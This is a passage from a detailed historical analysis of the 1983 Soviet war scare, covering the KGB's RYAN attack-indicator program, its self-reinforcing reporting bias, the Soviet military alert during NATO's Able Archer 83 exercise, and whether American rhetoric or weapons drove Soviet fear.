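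Civil defense signs included large blood or vaccination drives and spot checks on fallout shelters. The KGB also expected a government preparing for war to move important papers to hardened archives and close museums so that staff could evacuate the artifacts. Economic signs included the transfer of large assets to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. Stalin's chief of military intelligence had similarly wanted to watch mutton prices before the German invasion.

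Fischer thinks the KGB's institute was reusing lessons from 1941, and that it assumed the West would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would. An army needs to stockpile meat and oil before a long campaign, but a nuclear missile crew does not need them to launch. Shapkin told the East Germans that about a third of American nuclear forces were always on high alert, so a decision to attack might not produce all the signs on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs of preparations that an attacker could not skip.

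Some items on the list were sensible. Watching communications lines, missile depots and the movements of people who could order a launch might well have revealed a planned attack. Jones thinks the full list makes the program look more rational than the shorter one Gordievsky published. The KGB had also identified two presidential aircraft equipped to keep operating during a nuclear war.

The catalogue grew slowly and in October 1983 was still seven binders of possible signs. Schaefer dates the list of 292 indicators to 1984 or 1985, while Miles says the services did not settle the final 292 until 1986. The KGB had circulated a summary catalogue by August 1984, so the disagreement may be over when a working draft became final. Either way, no final list existed during Able Archer. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, "albeit in varying degrees."

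### A computer's estimate of Soviet decline

The PFIAB report, as Jones and colleagues summarize it, also describes a computer model that Soviet military and economic specialists built to help determine whether and when the United States would attack. The model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including signs that agents reported from abroad. By 1984, it calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, which also relies on the PFIAB report, dates the program to 1979.

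A figure of 45 percent measures relative strength, not the chance of an attack. To treat it as a warning of attack, someone had to assume that the United States would strike once it was strong enough, which is the step from superiority to first-strike intent that the Soviets are supposed to have taken in 1983. The computer could not test that assumption. Its designers also could not estimate the weights from past cases, because no nuclear power had ever attacked another, so they must have relied heavily on judgment. The result could therefore have reflected officials' existing belief that their country was falling behind, and those officials could have mistaken it for an independent measurement.

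It is uncertain how much the model mattered to the KGB. According to the Stasi files, in August 1984 the KGB was still revising its plans for research and for buying equipment to process RYAN reports in real time. Shapkin warned his hosts that, in Soviet experience, computer projects whose logic and software were not fully worked out might never go into use. Both Schaefer and colleagues and Jones and colleagues treat this as a snide remark by Wolf about Soviet computing, but in Wolf's note the warning is Shapkin's, so the doubt came from the KGB itself. Gordievsky said the Ministry of Defense had a large model of this kind, so the military may have had a working model of relative power while the KGB still lacked a system for sorting its spies' reports.

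### How the search could feed the fear

Gordievsky called RYAN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment." Moscow told its stations to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Officers in the West saw no such preparations but had to report alarming information anyway. Moscow read the reports, became alarmed and asked for more. The PFIAB similarly described a "self-reinforcing cycle." The Center for Public Integrity repeats this argument, writing that officers who did not believe in the threat "dutifully" sent whatever suspicious evidence they could find.

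If this is right, Soviet fear could have grown without any new American provocation and without anyone lying. An officer could accurately report a full parking lot without including his doubts about what it meant.

The list made this worse because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and count evidence that supports what one already believes. It included only signs of attack, not reassuring ones such as a quiet week at the Pentagon, a president on his ranch or a successful round of arms talks. The KGB's monthly report for October 1986, *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), recorded a marked increase in activity among NATO's leaders after the Reykjavik summit, including consultations on its results. Reagan and Gorbachev had just discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons, so the allies naturally wanted to discuss the summit, but the KGB filed their consultations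 under signs of a surprise attack.

The KGB also discounted evidence that should have reassured it. Eastern agents inside NATO headquarters had described in detail the alliance's "crisis management" system, which was meant to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defense. According to Fischer, the KGB and the Stasi decided that the system could be used for attack as well as defense. The February 1983 instructions likewise warned that the West might attack under the guise of maneuvers. NATO held maneuvers every autumn, so this sign would appear whether or not an attack was coming.

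Attacks are so rare that even a good alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States prepares an attack in one month out of a thousand, and that the KGB has an alarm that never misses a real attack and goes off by mistake in only one ordinary month in a hundred. Over a thousand months the alarm will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false.

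RYAN's signs were much weaker than that. Suppose an analyst starts with the same one-in-a-thousand estimate and watches ten independent signs, each of which appears in 90 percent of the months when an attack is in preparation and in 30 percent of ordinary months, since offices work late and hospitals collect blood for many reasons. In an ordinary month, about three of the ten signs will appear. Each sign that appears multiplies the odds of an attack by 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3), and each missing sign divides them by 7 (0.7 divided by 0.1). Together, the three signs multiply the odds by 27, but the seven missing ones divide them by more than 800,000. The analyst should end the month almost certain that no attack is coming.

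If stations report only the signs they see, and the analyst forgets the others, each ordinary month multiplies the odds of an attack by 27. The estimate rises from 0.1 percent to 2.6 percent after one month, 42 percent after two, and 95 percent after three. This exaggerates the speed, because real signs are not independent. A long budget fight, for example, might fill the same parking lot three months in a row. But an analyst who counts only positive signs can still become almost certain of an attack just by waiting.

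In principle, the KGB could have found a lack of warning signs reassuring. This would have worked best with the short list Shapkin wanted, because if an attacker cannot do without a step, its absence rules out an attack. With the longer list, a lack of signs meant less. The Stasi could not cover 66 of the 292 indicators at all, so a lack of reports on those was not evidence of safety. Analysts who expected the Americans to hide their preparations would not have been very reassured either.

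Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, dismissed RYAN as "window dressing." He said it amounted to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. If the 1983 reports were like that, they would have calmed their readers. But Bakatin took over the KGB in 1991, and the monthly summaries that historians have seen begin in August 1986, under Gorbachev. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) gives a fairly sober account of Able Archer 87, describing it as a staff exercise in moving from peace to war. Jones regrets that no RYAN report from November 1983 is available for comparison.

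### How much of RYAN existed in 1983

Miles objects to the feedback argument because RYAN was not yet working. In February 1983 its planners described it as a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation," mainly into the use of computers in intelligence analysis. The KGB housed it in a research institute rather than in one of the directorates that ran spies, and until early 1985 officials usually called it a "problem" rather than an operation. In Moscow on February 9, 1983, Mielke told Chebrikov that consultations had to continue, and Chebrikov agreed that the work was "definitely not finalized."

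| Part of the system | Position in November 1983 | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to KGB stations | In force since February 1983 | KGB drafts more specific ones in 1984 |
| List of indicators | Seven binders of possible signs | Catalogue in 1984, final 292 by 1986 |
| Special division in Moscow | None | Created in July 1984 |
| East German collection | Under discussion | Ordered in February 1985 |
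| Computer analysis of reports | Under research | Still inadequate in 1986 |

About a month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told Wolf that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken," according to the record of their talks that Miles quotes. That record, the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), has a cover letter dated November 7, the day the exercise began, a coincidence that Jones calls eyebrow-raising. But the Stasi dated the attached notes October 4, so they are not evidence of what Kryuchkov thought about the exercise.

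Many of the people who ran RYAN did not believe in it. Wolf called it a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Gordievsky, the main witness to the danger, said more than once that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take RYAN seriously. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought his own government should be just as wary of any system Soviet scientists designed. Mielke worried instead that the KGB cared only about a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and was neglecting other ways a war might start, such as a crisis in Central Europe that led to fighting on German soil.

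This skepticism supports Miles on one important point, that Soviet leaders would hardly have launched a nuclear war on the basis of a system whose own managers were still arguing about what to put into it. The skepticism weakens the feedback argument less, because that argument already includes the officers' disbelief. Wolf thought RYAN was a waste of time, yet he helped build an East German version with its own catalogue, situation center and annual drills. A junior officer in London was unlikely to refuse if a man of Wolf's rank complied.

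The circle could work without a computer or a finished list, as long as stations had orders to report signs of attack and headquarters read the reports. The KGB met both conditions from February 1983. The Wilson Center writes that a worldwide KGB network had been monitoring indicators since 1981, which is hard to reconcile with the Stasi files unless it refers to ordinary intelligence work under Andropov's general order. The National Security Archive (2014) lists among its holdings a March 9, 1984, paper from Bulgaria's interior ministry on the "improvement" of a system for detecting RYAN indications. The title suggests that some kind of system existed a few months after Able Archer but does not show how well it worked.

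Nobody has yet shown that RYAN reports made Soviet leaders more afraid. That would require a 1983 station report and evidence that a senior official read it and changed his mind. There is some evidence that Andropov was reading intelligence reports. In September 1983 Kryuchkov told Mielke that the general secretary, supposedly on vacation, spent half of each day on them, including the KGB's and the Stasi's, but he did not say that they included RYAN material.

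There is also evidence that not everyone shared the alarm. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, three months after the instructions went out, Andropov asked for an assessment of American intentions. Gromyko replied that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles "without enough reason," and that their allies would oppose a first strike. The army had its own sources, since military intelligence watched the readiness of Western forces while the KGB concentrated on political decisions.

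Only a narrower version of Gordievsky's feedback argument holds up. The KGB asked only for evidence that an attack was coming, from people who mostly thought they already knew whether one was, and it had no reliable way to weigh their reports. This would have tended to sustain an existing fear of attack, but it cannot have created that fear, because Andropov gave his order before there were any reports.

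The later history of RYAN also suggests that the reports alone had limited influence on Soviet leaders. The KGB assigned 300 positions to the project in 1984 and kept it running until late 1991, with monthly reports in the same one-sided format. If such reports reliably frightened their readers, Soviet leaders should have been more frightened in 1987 than in 1983, but in 1987 Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated the Pershing II. Schaefer suggests that the anxiety RYAN encouraged may even have helped push Moscow toward disarmament, though that would be hard to prove.

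Dobrynin, ambassador in Washington under every Soviet leader from Khrushchev to Gorbachev, wrote that Andropov was the "probable exception" among them, the only one who may have believed that an attack could come at any moment. In a very private conversation, Andropov told Dobrynin that Reagan was unpredictable and that one should expect anything from him. RYAN was most dangerous while Andropov, who held this view and had ordered the operation, was also the most important reader of its reports.

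## What the Soviet military did during Able Archer 83

On the evening of November 2, 1983, five days before Able Archer began, the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. American eavesdroppers picked up parts of this alert, so there is evidence that Soviet commanders acted, though nobody has shown that a RYAN report changed any Kremlin leader's mind. How much fear the alert reveals depends on what the commanders already knew about the exercise and when they ended the alert.

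### NATO's script, day by day

Able Archer rehearsed how NATO headquarters would request, approve and pass on an order to use nuclear weapons. The best public account of how the exercise unfolded is a six-page summary by SHAPE, the headquarters of NATO's supreme commander in Europe. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013) includes it alongside American Air Force reports on the exercise.

In the script, NATO was "Blue" and the Warsaw Pact was "Orange." Orange attacked on November 4 and began using chemical weapons on November 6. Nobody acted out these events, which were written as background so that the staffs would start play on Monday, November 7, in a war that was already going badly.

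Early that Monday, Sir Peter Terry, the British air marshal playing the supreme commander, asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. On Tuesday morning he requested limited strikes on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Stand-ins for the NATO governments, including small teams in Washington and London, approved the request that evening, and the simulated strikes took place on Wednesday morning. Orange kept advancing, so late on Wednesday Terry asked for a second round. He got approval on Thursday afternoon and launched the strikes on the morning of Friday, November 11, when the exercise ended on schedule.

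Able Archer was the last exercise in Autumn Forge 83, a series of at least six. The biggest was Reforger, which practiced reinforcing West Germany. Over eight days, transport planes keeping radio silence carried 16,044 American soldiers across the Atlantic. The whole series brought over about 19,000 in some 170 flights. A simulated land war followed, and Able Archer picked up the scenario at the point where the war turned nuclear. Soviet observers therefore saw troops arrive and fight before headquarters asked for nuclear weapons, the same order NATO expected in a real war.

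### What was new in 1983

The airlift was less secretive than its radio silence suggests. It was part of the fifteenth Reforger exercise, which 27 observers attended under the 1975 Helsinki agreement, which encouraged governments to let others watch their maneuvers.

Other features were new. Headquarters tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the planners added a conventional phase before the nuclear one. Staffs also practiced moving from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones, where some worked in helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. The PFIAB, in a passage reproduced by the National Security Archive, thought "special wrinkles" like these had probably fueled Soviet anxieties. Before the exercise, for instance, messages had moved NATO forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft had also taxied out of their hangars carrying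 realistic dummy warheads.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported that the dummies fooled Soviet spies, but no one has published a Soviet report that mentions the dummies.

The Strategic Air Command had sent nine officers to advise on the use of B-52 bombers in simulated conventional raids. Staff repeatedly called these raids "strikes," a word that suggested nuclear attack. The Air Force's after-action report described the slips as a "sensitive, political issue," since an eavesdropper might conclude that the bombers were carrying nuclear weapons. The concern was about remarks made over insecure lines, but the report did not claim that anyone had made one.

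Some of the changes made the exercise milder. NATO's supreme commander had decided beforehand to reduce the nuclear exchange, and according to SHAPE's summary there was less nuclear play than in previous years. NATO had also gone through the steps to general war eight months earlier, in Wintex-Cimex 83, although Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said he could not remember an exercise since the 1960s that had done so. In Wintex, the staffs simulated full mobilization, approved nuclear release requests and reached DEFCON 1, the highest American state of readiness. Soviet intelligence officers who had followed Wintex in March had little reason to find the November script shocking.

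During Able Archer, the US Air Force ran local tests at Ramstein and other bases in which crews simulated preparing combat aircraft for war. Miles notes that missile crews also took Pershing 1a missiles to their dispersal sites. These older Pershings had a range of no more than 740 kilometers and could not have come close to Moscow. Still, anyone watching an American base that week might have seen more than a paper exercise.

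### The missing leaders

None of the most senior American or British leaders took part in the exercise. Reagan was traveling in Asia from November 8, and Margaret Thatcher spent two days of that week in Bonn. People disagree about whether anyone deliberately kept the Americans out.

McFarlane recalled officials warning him that an exercise involving the real leaders could alarm the Soviets. He said he raised this with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and they agreed that there should be "some very obvious missing players," including the president, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to The World, the original scenario gave major roles to Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and also included Reagan. Weinberger did not remember the conversation and said politely that McFarlane's memory was better than his own. SHAPE's chief historian, Gregory Pedlow,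 writes that nobody ever planned to involve national leaders.

Pedlow and McFarlane may both be right, if Pedlow is describing NATO's plans and McFarlane a proposal made in Washington. After Wintex, Weinberger's own representatives had complained that too few senior people were playing, so it is plausible that someone suggested adding them to Able Archer. If McFarlane did have them removed, at least one senior official saw the danger of misreading before the exercise began. There is firmer evidence of such caution from a month later. On December 8 Colin Powell, then Weinberger's military assistant, warned in a memorandum that a nuclear exercise planned for the spring could be seen as showing an intent to use nuclear weapons. Jones has found no similar memorandum about Able Archer.

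### The Soviet alert

Soviet forces usually responded to Able Archer by collecting more intelligence and raising readiness at selected garrisons. In 1983 they did more. According to the PFIAB report, as Jones and colleagues summarize it, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents seas, significantly more than in earlier years. The board thought the flights were probably meant to check whether the US Navy was moving forward. All other military flying stopped from November 4 to November 10, "probably" to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters also carried nuclear warheads from storage sites to the units that would use them.

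Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, gave a more detailed account in a 1989 memorandum posted by the National Security Archive. On November 2, he wrote, the Soviet air divisions in East Germany received orders to man their command posts around the clock with extra staff, and to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at 30 minutes' notice to "destroy first-line enemy targets." If the order applied to the whole Soviet force in East Germany, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

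One squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, and that these were live weapons for war. In Poland, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the commander of the Soviet air forces, put all units of the 4th Air Army on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons."

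Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, write that the squadrons in East Germany had orders to load nuclear bombs. That is a reasonable inference, especially if helicopters were delivering warheads, but in the uncensored passages of his memorandum, Perroots explicitly connects nuclear weapons only with the units in Poland.

How far the alert spread beyond the air force is less certain. Miles reports that some intercontinental missile bases raised their readiness and practiced launches, but never came close to the level required for war. Marshal Akhromeyev of the General Staff denied that there had been a general alert, and according to the CIA's reply to Perroots, no other strategic forces adopted the posture seen in the air units. The aircraft in Germany and Poland were among the forces nearest to NATO, so they would have been early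 targets in a war.

According to the 1984 American estimate, which Jones published in a later part of his collection, the units' orders said they were raising their readiness because of a "threat of possible aggression" against the Warsaw Pact. The estimate still classed the alert as a Soviet counter-exercise.

### What remains secret

The list is incomplete because American and British censors have withheld parts of the record. The public text of the PFIAB report omits several Soviet actions. Jones and colleagues think that two of them involved nuclear preparations, because censors left in a phrase about 30-minute readiness and "assigning priority targets." The report also discusses a possible "force-wide" Soviet alert, which Americans had not seen since the Second World War, but the redactions make it unclear whether the board thought one had happened. Two more Soviet reactions are blacked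 out in the 1984 estimate.

According to Unredacted's *First page of paramount Able Archer 83 report declassified by British archive* (2014), the British government had released only the cover page of its main study of Soviet preparations for war.

The State Department printed the Perroots memorandum in an official volume in February 2021 and later took the volume off its website. In 2022 the National Security Archive compared the public text with a version the CIA had censored. After an appeals court upheld the CIA's position in 2024, the State Department reissued the volume without its war-scare records. The National Security Archive has since published copies of those records.

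### Dates that do not agree

| Date | NATO's script | Reported events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2 | | Alert begins in East Germany in the evening |
| November 4 | Orange attacks and NATO declares a general alert | Halt to Soviet flying begins, according to the PFIAB |
| November 5 | | Perroots reads an intercept about the alert |
| November 7 | Play begins | Anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution |
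| November 8 | Stand-in governments approve nuclear use | KGB cable about an American alert, on this date or the next |
| November 9 | Limited nuclear strikes in the morning | Alert ends, according to Miles; a photograph shows armed Soviet fighters |
| November 10 | Approval of a second round | Halt to flying ends, according to the PFIAB |
| November 11 | Second round, then the exercise ends | |

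Perroots believed Able Archer started on November 3, and Gordievsky gave November 2, but SHAPE and the Air Force reports agree on November 7. Perroots may have counted the earlier messages that moved NATO forces through their alert stages as part of the exercise. Soviet radio operators could have heard those messages too, which might help explain why the Soviet alert came so early.

Sources differ on when the halt to flying began. Perroots describes a secret order that grounded aircraft from November 3, while the PFIAB dates the halt from November 4. The fictional war in NATO's script also began on November 4, but no evidence shows that the Soviets chose the date for that reason.

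Miles writes that the Warsaw Pact lifted its alert on November 9, just as the exercise script reached nuclear use, and argues that leaders who feared a disguised attack would not have relaxed at the most dangerous moment. But according to the PFIAB, the halt to flying continued through November 10. A satellite or aerial photograph taken around November 9 showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defense alert in East Germany. An American intelligence report of December 2 also had the dates "2–11 November" in its title, though these may refer to the exercise rather than the alert.

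The commanders might have ended the 30-minute readiness on November 9 and resumed normal flying a day or two later, but nobody has produced an order confirming this. Even if Miles's date is right, the hour matters, because anyone who feared a real launch on Wednesday morning could have relaxed that afternoon. But the exercise's larger strike was still to come on Friday, and a badly frightened commander would probably have waited for it to pass. Miles's argument is good, but the conflicting dates make it less decisive than he suggests.

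### Signs that Moscow recognized the exercise

Eastern Bloc officers had watched Able Archer for years. Miles found that in September 1983 East Germany's defense minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told the party leader, Erich Honecker, that the coming maneuvers would unfold as before, with fewer troops. An East German military study described the exercise's scenario as a war that turned nuclear after a chemical attack, with five days of limited nuclear use. According to the study, the nuclear part served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect how NATO saw the world.

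This study does not quite prove that they had read the script for the November exercise, because its title refers to the coming Wintex exercise, which NATO held in March. But Miles explains that Eastern analysts treated Wintex and Able Archer as closely linked, so the study still shows that they knew the pattern of these exercises. A Czechoslovak account of Able Archer, just over a page long, is equally calm, but it dates from 1984, when it was already known that the exercise had passed without incident.

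We don't know when Rainer Rupp's reassuring report from inside NATO headquarters reached the Soviet General Staff or who read it there, which limits what we can learn from it.

The General Staff could also monitor NATO's signals itself. Gelii Batenin, one of its officers, said that the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognize a genuine order. Kryuchkov of the KGB said much the same. Their accounts undercut the claim that Moscow panicked because new NATO codes left it unable to follow NATO's communications. Detecting a release order would have given only short notice, though, since the order comes at the end of preparations for an attack. Officers who relied on this warning had a reason to keep aircraft armed and close to ready.

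The Politburo does not seem to have discussed the exercise. Miles points out that Soviet doctrine required the Politburo's involvement in a pre-emptive strike, so its members would have had to hear about any credible sign of attack. Their silence is strong evidence that nobody came close to ordering a strike. It is weaker evidence against a regional air alert, which, according to Perroots, Kutakhov ordered himself.

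The missile officers had another explanation. One of them, interviewed in 2007, remembered his superiors telling crews in the bunkers that an attack was more likely because of the November 7 holiday. This explains higher readiness at missile bases on the holiday itself, but not why the air divisions went on alert five days earlier with orders that mentioned aggression.

An officer could be calm about an exercise and still take precautions. Akhromeyev, for example, recalled that he felt no immediate threat of war but believed in 1983 that the United States was pressing for world supremacy, and that this could lead to a war "on the initiative of the United States."

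### The disputed flash telegram

Gordievsky reported two KGB messages from that week but had the text of only one. On November 5, Moscow told its London station that seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the order to strike. It asked officers to watch for alerts at military bases and new channels of communication. Jones notes that Gordievsky and his co-author printed this message only in English, without the Russian facsimile they gave for other documents.

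Gordievsky's memory is the only source for the flash telegram, an urgent message sent on November 8 or 9. He recalled that it reported an alert at American bases and implied that one of several possible explanations was that the countdown to a first strike had begun. American forces had not gone on alert.

Miles counts the lack of a copy of the telegram against the story. This is a real problem, although the KGB's archives are closed. It matters less that KGB officers in Washington do not remember the telegram, because Moscow sent it to stations in Western Europe, according to Jones's summary of Gordievsky's account.

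The message could also have been an honest mistake. American crews were practicing readying aircraft at Ramstein and elsewhere, and a lookout near a base might well have reported that as an alert. Mark Kramer's suggestion that Gordievsky misread a passed-on rumor would also fit. A message that offered a first strike as one possibility among several would have been a request to check rather than a declaration that war was coming.

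If Gordievsky's and Miles's dates are both right, the KGB was warning of a possible countdown at almost the same time as the air force was standing down. Either the two organizations were not sharing their judgments, or neither took the warning very seriously. Akhromeyev's remark that the General Staff would not have briefed a KGB officer on its secrets makes the first explanation believable.

### The false alarm of September 26

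Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite alarm five weeks before the air alert. If the alarm had been real, the missiles would have landed within about 25 minutes, but he and the General Staff treated it as false without hesitation.

Miles's evidence for this comes from interviews and memoirs published a decade or more later, but nothing in it suggests that the senior officers wavered. They did not seriously expect a sudden attack on a quiet night, at least not on the basis of a new machine's warning.

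The same armed forces put bombers on 30-minute alert in November, on far less alarming evidence, but the consequences of acting were very different. Acting on the September alarm could have meant launching nuclear missiles within minutes, while acting on a worry about Able Archer meant keeping aircraft on the ground for a week. A general who put the chance of an American attack at one in a thousand could sensibly have refused to fire in September and still armed his bombers in November. Petrov's case therefore makes it unlikely that commanders were expecting war, but it is weak evidence of whether they thought war likely enough to prepare for.

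### Perroots's decision not to respond

On the morning of November 5, Perroots read a U.S. National Security Agency report about the alert in East Germany. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces, beyond the exercise's simulated alert. Perroots replied that the evidence was too thin to justify raising it, but that they should watch carefully.

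He did not know about the alert in Poland, because the intercept that revealed it came from a sensitive source and was not reported until December 2. He also missed the halt to flying, because each day without flights had an innocent explanation. Aircraft did not fly on Thursday or Friday, and a weekend and a Monday holiday followed. By the time the photograph of armed fighters triggered a warning, the aircraft had been grounded for a week. No President's Daily Brief during Able Archer mentioned the exercise or the Soviet response.

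In his memorandum, Perroots wrote that he was no longer sure what he would have advised had he known the rest. He proposed moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday because the overlap created a warning problem "that can never be solved." He was most worried by Gordievsky's report that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from NATO's State Orange, an alert level unrelated to the exercise's enemy of the same name. NATO was simulating State Orange when Minter asked his question. Loading real weapons onto bombers at that moment would have matched what Moscow was supposedly looking for.

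The argument that the exercise was dangerous depends on several uncertain steps. Gordievsky knew nothing about the Soviet military alert, and nobody has shown that air commanders in Germany used the KGB's ideas about how an attack would begin. Even so, two air forces could have armed against each other, each responding to the other's precautions with more of its own, without anyone in Moscow or Washington wanting a war.

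The CIA analysts who replied to Perroots thought his memorandum raised no new issues about Soviet strategy, but they accepted his complaint about Washington's support for its commanders as legitimate. In their summary, he feared that another officer in his place, even with better intelligence, might recommend an alert with "serious escalatory consequences" unless Washington's assessments arrived in time. The PFIAB called his own decision not to recommend an alert fortunate but ill-informed.

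The participants at SHAPE knew even less than Perroots. Terry later said that "no such scare arose at that time," and none of the senior officers Pedlow interviewed in 2006 remembered an unusual Soviet reaction. Their recollections are good evidence of how the exercise felt to participants but poor evidence of what the Soviet military did, because Washington removed every mention of Able Archer and the Soviet response from the version of the 1984 estimate it gave its allies.

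### Which measures suggest fear

In June 1984, CIA director William Casey wrote to Reagan that bluster is meant to burden the opponent while demanding little of the person blustering. He argued that the Soviet military measures of the previous months had placed a heavy burden on the Soviets themselves, which gave their expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness." The next day, two of the officials chiefly responsible for writing the 1984 estimate urged Casey to make clear that he did not mean there was any immediate danger.

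The secrecy of the Soviet measures is a second test of whether they were meant as a message, because a government that wants to send a message has to make sure the other side receives it. A message that took a week or a month to arrive would have been inefficient, although Moscow might have assumed that the Americans would find out, and some American analysts did suspect that the Soviets meant them to.

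| Soviet measure | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 36 intelligence flights | Both | The Soviets always watched the exercise, but they flew more missions than before |
| Higher readiness at some missile bases | Routine | Crews heard that the holiday was the reason, and readiness stayed well below the wartime level |
| Halt to other flying | Fear, though a limited one | It cost a week of training, and the Americans were slow to notice |
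| Armed fighter-bombers at 30 minutes' notice | Fear, though a limited one | The orders were secret and spoke of aggression |
| Warheads moved by helicopter | Probably fear | It went beyond the usual response, but its date and extent are not public |
| End of the alert on November 9, if the date is right | Routine | The script's largest strike was still two days away |
| Flash telegram | Both | It could be a warning or a passed-on rumor, and no copy is available |

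Miles reads the alerts as counter-signaling, a reminder that the Soviet Union was ready for any provocation. This explains the intelligence flights and missile drills well, since they resemble what both superpowers usually did during each other's maneuvers, but it is less convincing for the bombers that crews armed in secret. The simplest explanation for arming them is that Soviet air commanders thought an attack unlikely but did not want to lose their aircraft on the ground if they were wrong.

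The PFIAB went further and concluded that some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing "to preempt or counterattack." The orders are consistent with either, because a bomber that can take off in 30 minutes can strike first or retaliate before the next wave of missiles arrives.

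## Whether the words or the weapons drove the fear

By the time Soviet air commanders armed their bombers in November 1983, American officials had spent almost three years talking about prevailing in a nuclear war, ordering missiles that could destroy Soviet silos, and sending ships and aircraft up to the Soviet border. The talk may have caused the fear, as people who cite the episode as a warning against careless talk assume, but the missiles might have worried Moscow just as much if Reagan had been polite about them. Or perhaps the missiles could have served either defense or attack, and the talk persuaded Soviet leaders they were for attack.

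If hostile words caused the fear, it should have grown when the words began and faded when they stopped. If the weapons caused it, it should have followed their deployment, whatever anyone said. If the words determined how Moscow interpreted the weapons, similar weapons should have caused less worry under a president who spoke more gently.

### What the dates show

Soviet concern about a surprise attack predates Reagan's presidency. Jones quotes a Defense Department paper from about 1979 that summarized the Soviet view that the imperialists would start the next world war, probably by surprise, and that the main task was constant readiness to repel them. Miles found that Andropov's report on the KGB's work in 1980 already described the "timely detection" of an attack as its principal activity. Andropov signed that report at the end of March 1981, so he may have chosen the emphasis with the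 new president in mind. But a KGB institute had been studying early warning since 1979, which makes it more likely that the worry dates from the Carter years.

Soviet worry about American superiority also began under Carter. Miles quotes a Warsaw Pact assessment that "the arms race began under Carter" and that Reagan was now aiming for superiority. He presents this as an early view, but his footnote traces it to remarks that Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, made in October 1983. So even at the height of the alarm, a senior KGB officer still dated the arms race to Carter. In March 1985 Soviet specialists on the United States went further, judging that a second Carter term would have brought the same policy toward Moscow as Reagan's first.

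Reagan's words did not start the fear, but they may have increased it. In a 1989 memorandum answering Perroots, which the State Department reprints, CIA analysts dated the beginning of Soviet concern to NATO's missile deliberations in the late 1970s. They thought it intensified in 1981, after Reagan took office and as Brezhnev's health declined. Reagan's language could explain that timing, but his defense budget and the weakness of the Soviet leadership could explain it equally well.

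| Years | American talk | American weapons | Signs of Soviet alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Restrained, apart from the PD-59 leak | NATO decides to deploy missiles in Europe | A KGB institute studies early warning |
| 1981–82 | Harsh, with leaks about prevailing | MX and Trident D-5 in development | Andropov orders the KGB to look for attack preparations |
| 1983 | Harshest, with the evil empire speech | First Pershing IIs arrive late in the year | Detailed KGB instructions, public warnings, air alert |
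| 1984 | Milder from January | More Pershing IIs arrive | Army trucks miss the harvest and troop rotation slips |
| 1985–87 | Summits and a joint statement | MX enters service | RYAN continues, but Gorbachev signs the missile treaty |
| 1988–91 | Friendly | Trident D-5 enters service as the Pershing IIs go | RYAN continues until late 1991 |

The Soviet army's precautions continued well into 1984, although the Foreign Policy Research Institute writes that Soviet fears eased after the fall of 1983, and Soviet public warnings may have eased too. According to the CIA analysts, the spring of 1984 was the first time since the Second World War that the army did not send trucks to help with the harvest, although the PFIAB thought it had also happened in 1968. The analysts also noted disruption to the normal rotation of troops in central Europe. Reagan had softened his tone in January, so these measures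 outlasted the harsh language by at least several months.

The alarm faded over the next few years, while the MX and then the Trident D-5 entered service, which is hard to explain if the weapons alone caused the fear. One reply is that the Soviet Union had become harder to disarm, because its Topol mobile missiles and Perimeter command system entered service in 1985. Another is that the leadership had changed. Andropov died in February 1984 and Gorbachev took over in March 1985. In an interview with Russian Life (2013), Matlock said that tensions fell quickly once a new generation came to power.

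RYAN is a poor measure of how long the fear lasted. Its monthly reports continued through the Geneva summit, the missile treaty and the fall of the Berlin Wall. If they measure fear, nothing the Americans said or did had much effect on it. The KGB probably kept RYAN going because it had staff and a budget, and because no official wanted to be the one who cancelled the watch for a surprise attack. The decision to start RYAN is better evidence of fear, because somebody had to judge that the danger justified the effort.

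### What frightened the people who made the plans

The Soviets' most costly precautions responded to particular weapons. The harvest is one example. According to the CIA analysts, Soviet planners had long expected a crisis to give them warning of war, but NATO's new missiles made them doubt this, and they worried that the West might strike while the army's trucks were out in the fields. One of Jones's sources, summarizing the PFIAB's findings, said the Soviets also provided better bunkers and special communications for their leaders, because the Pershing II would leave them less time to take shelter.

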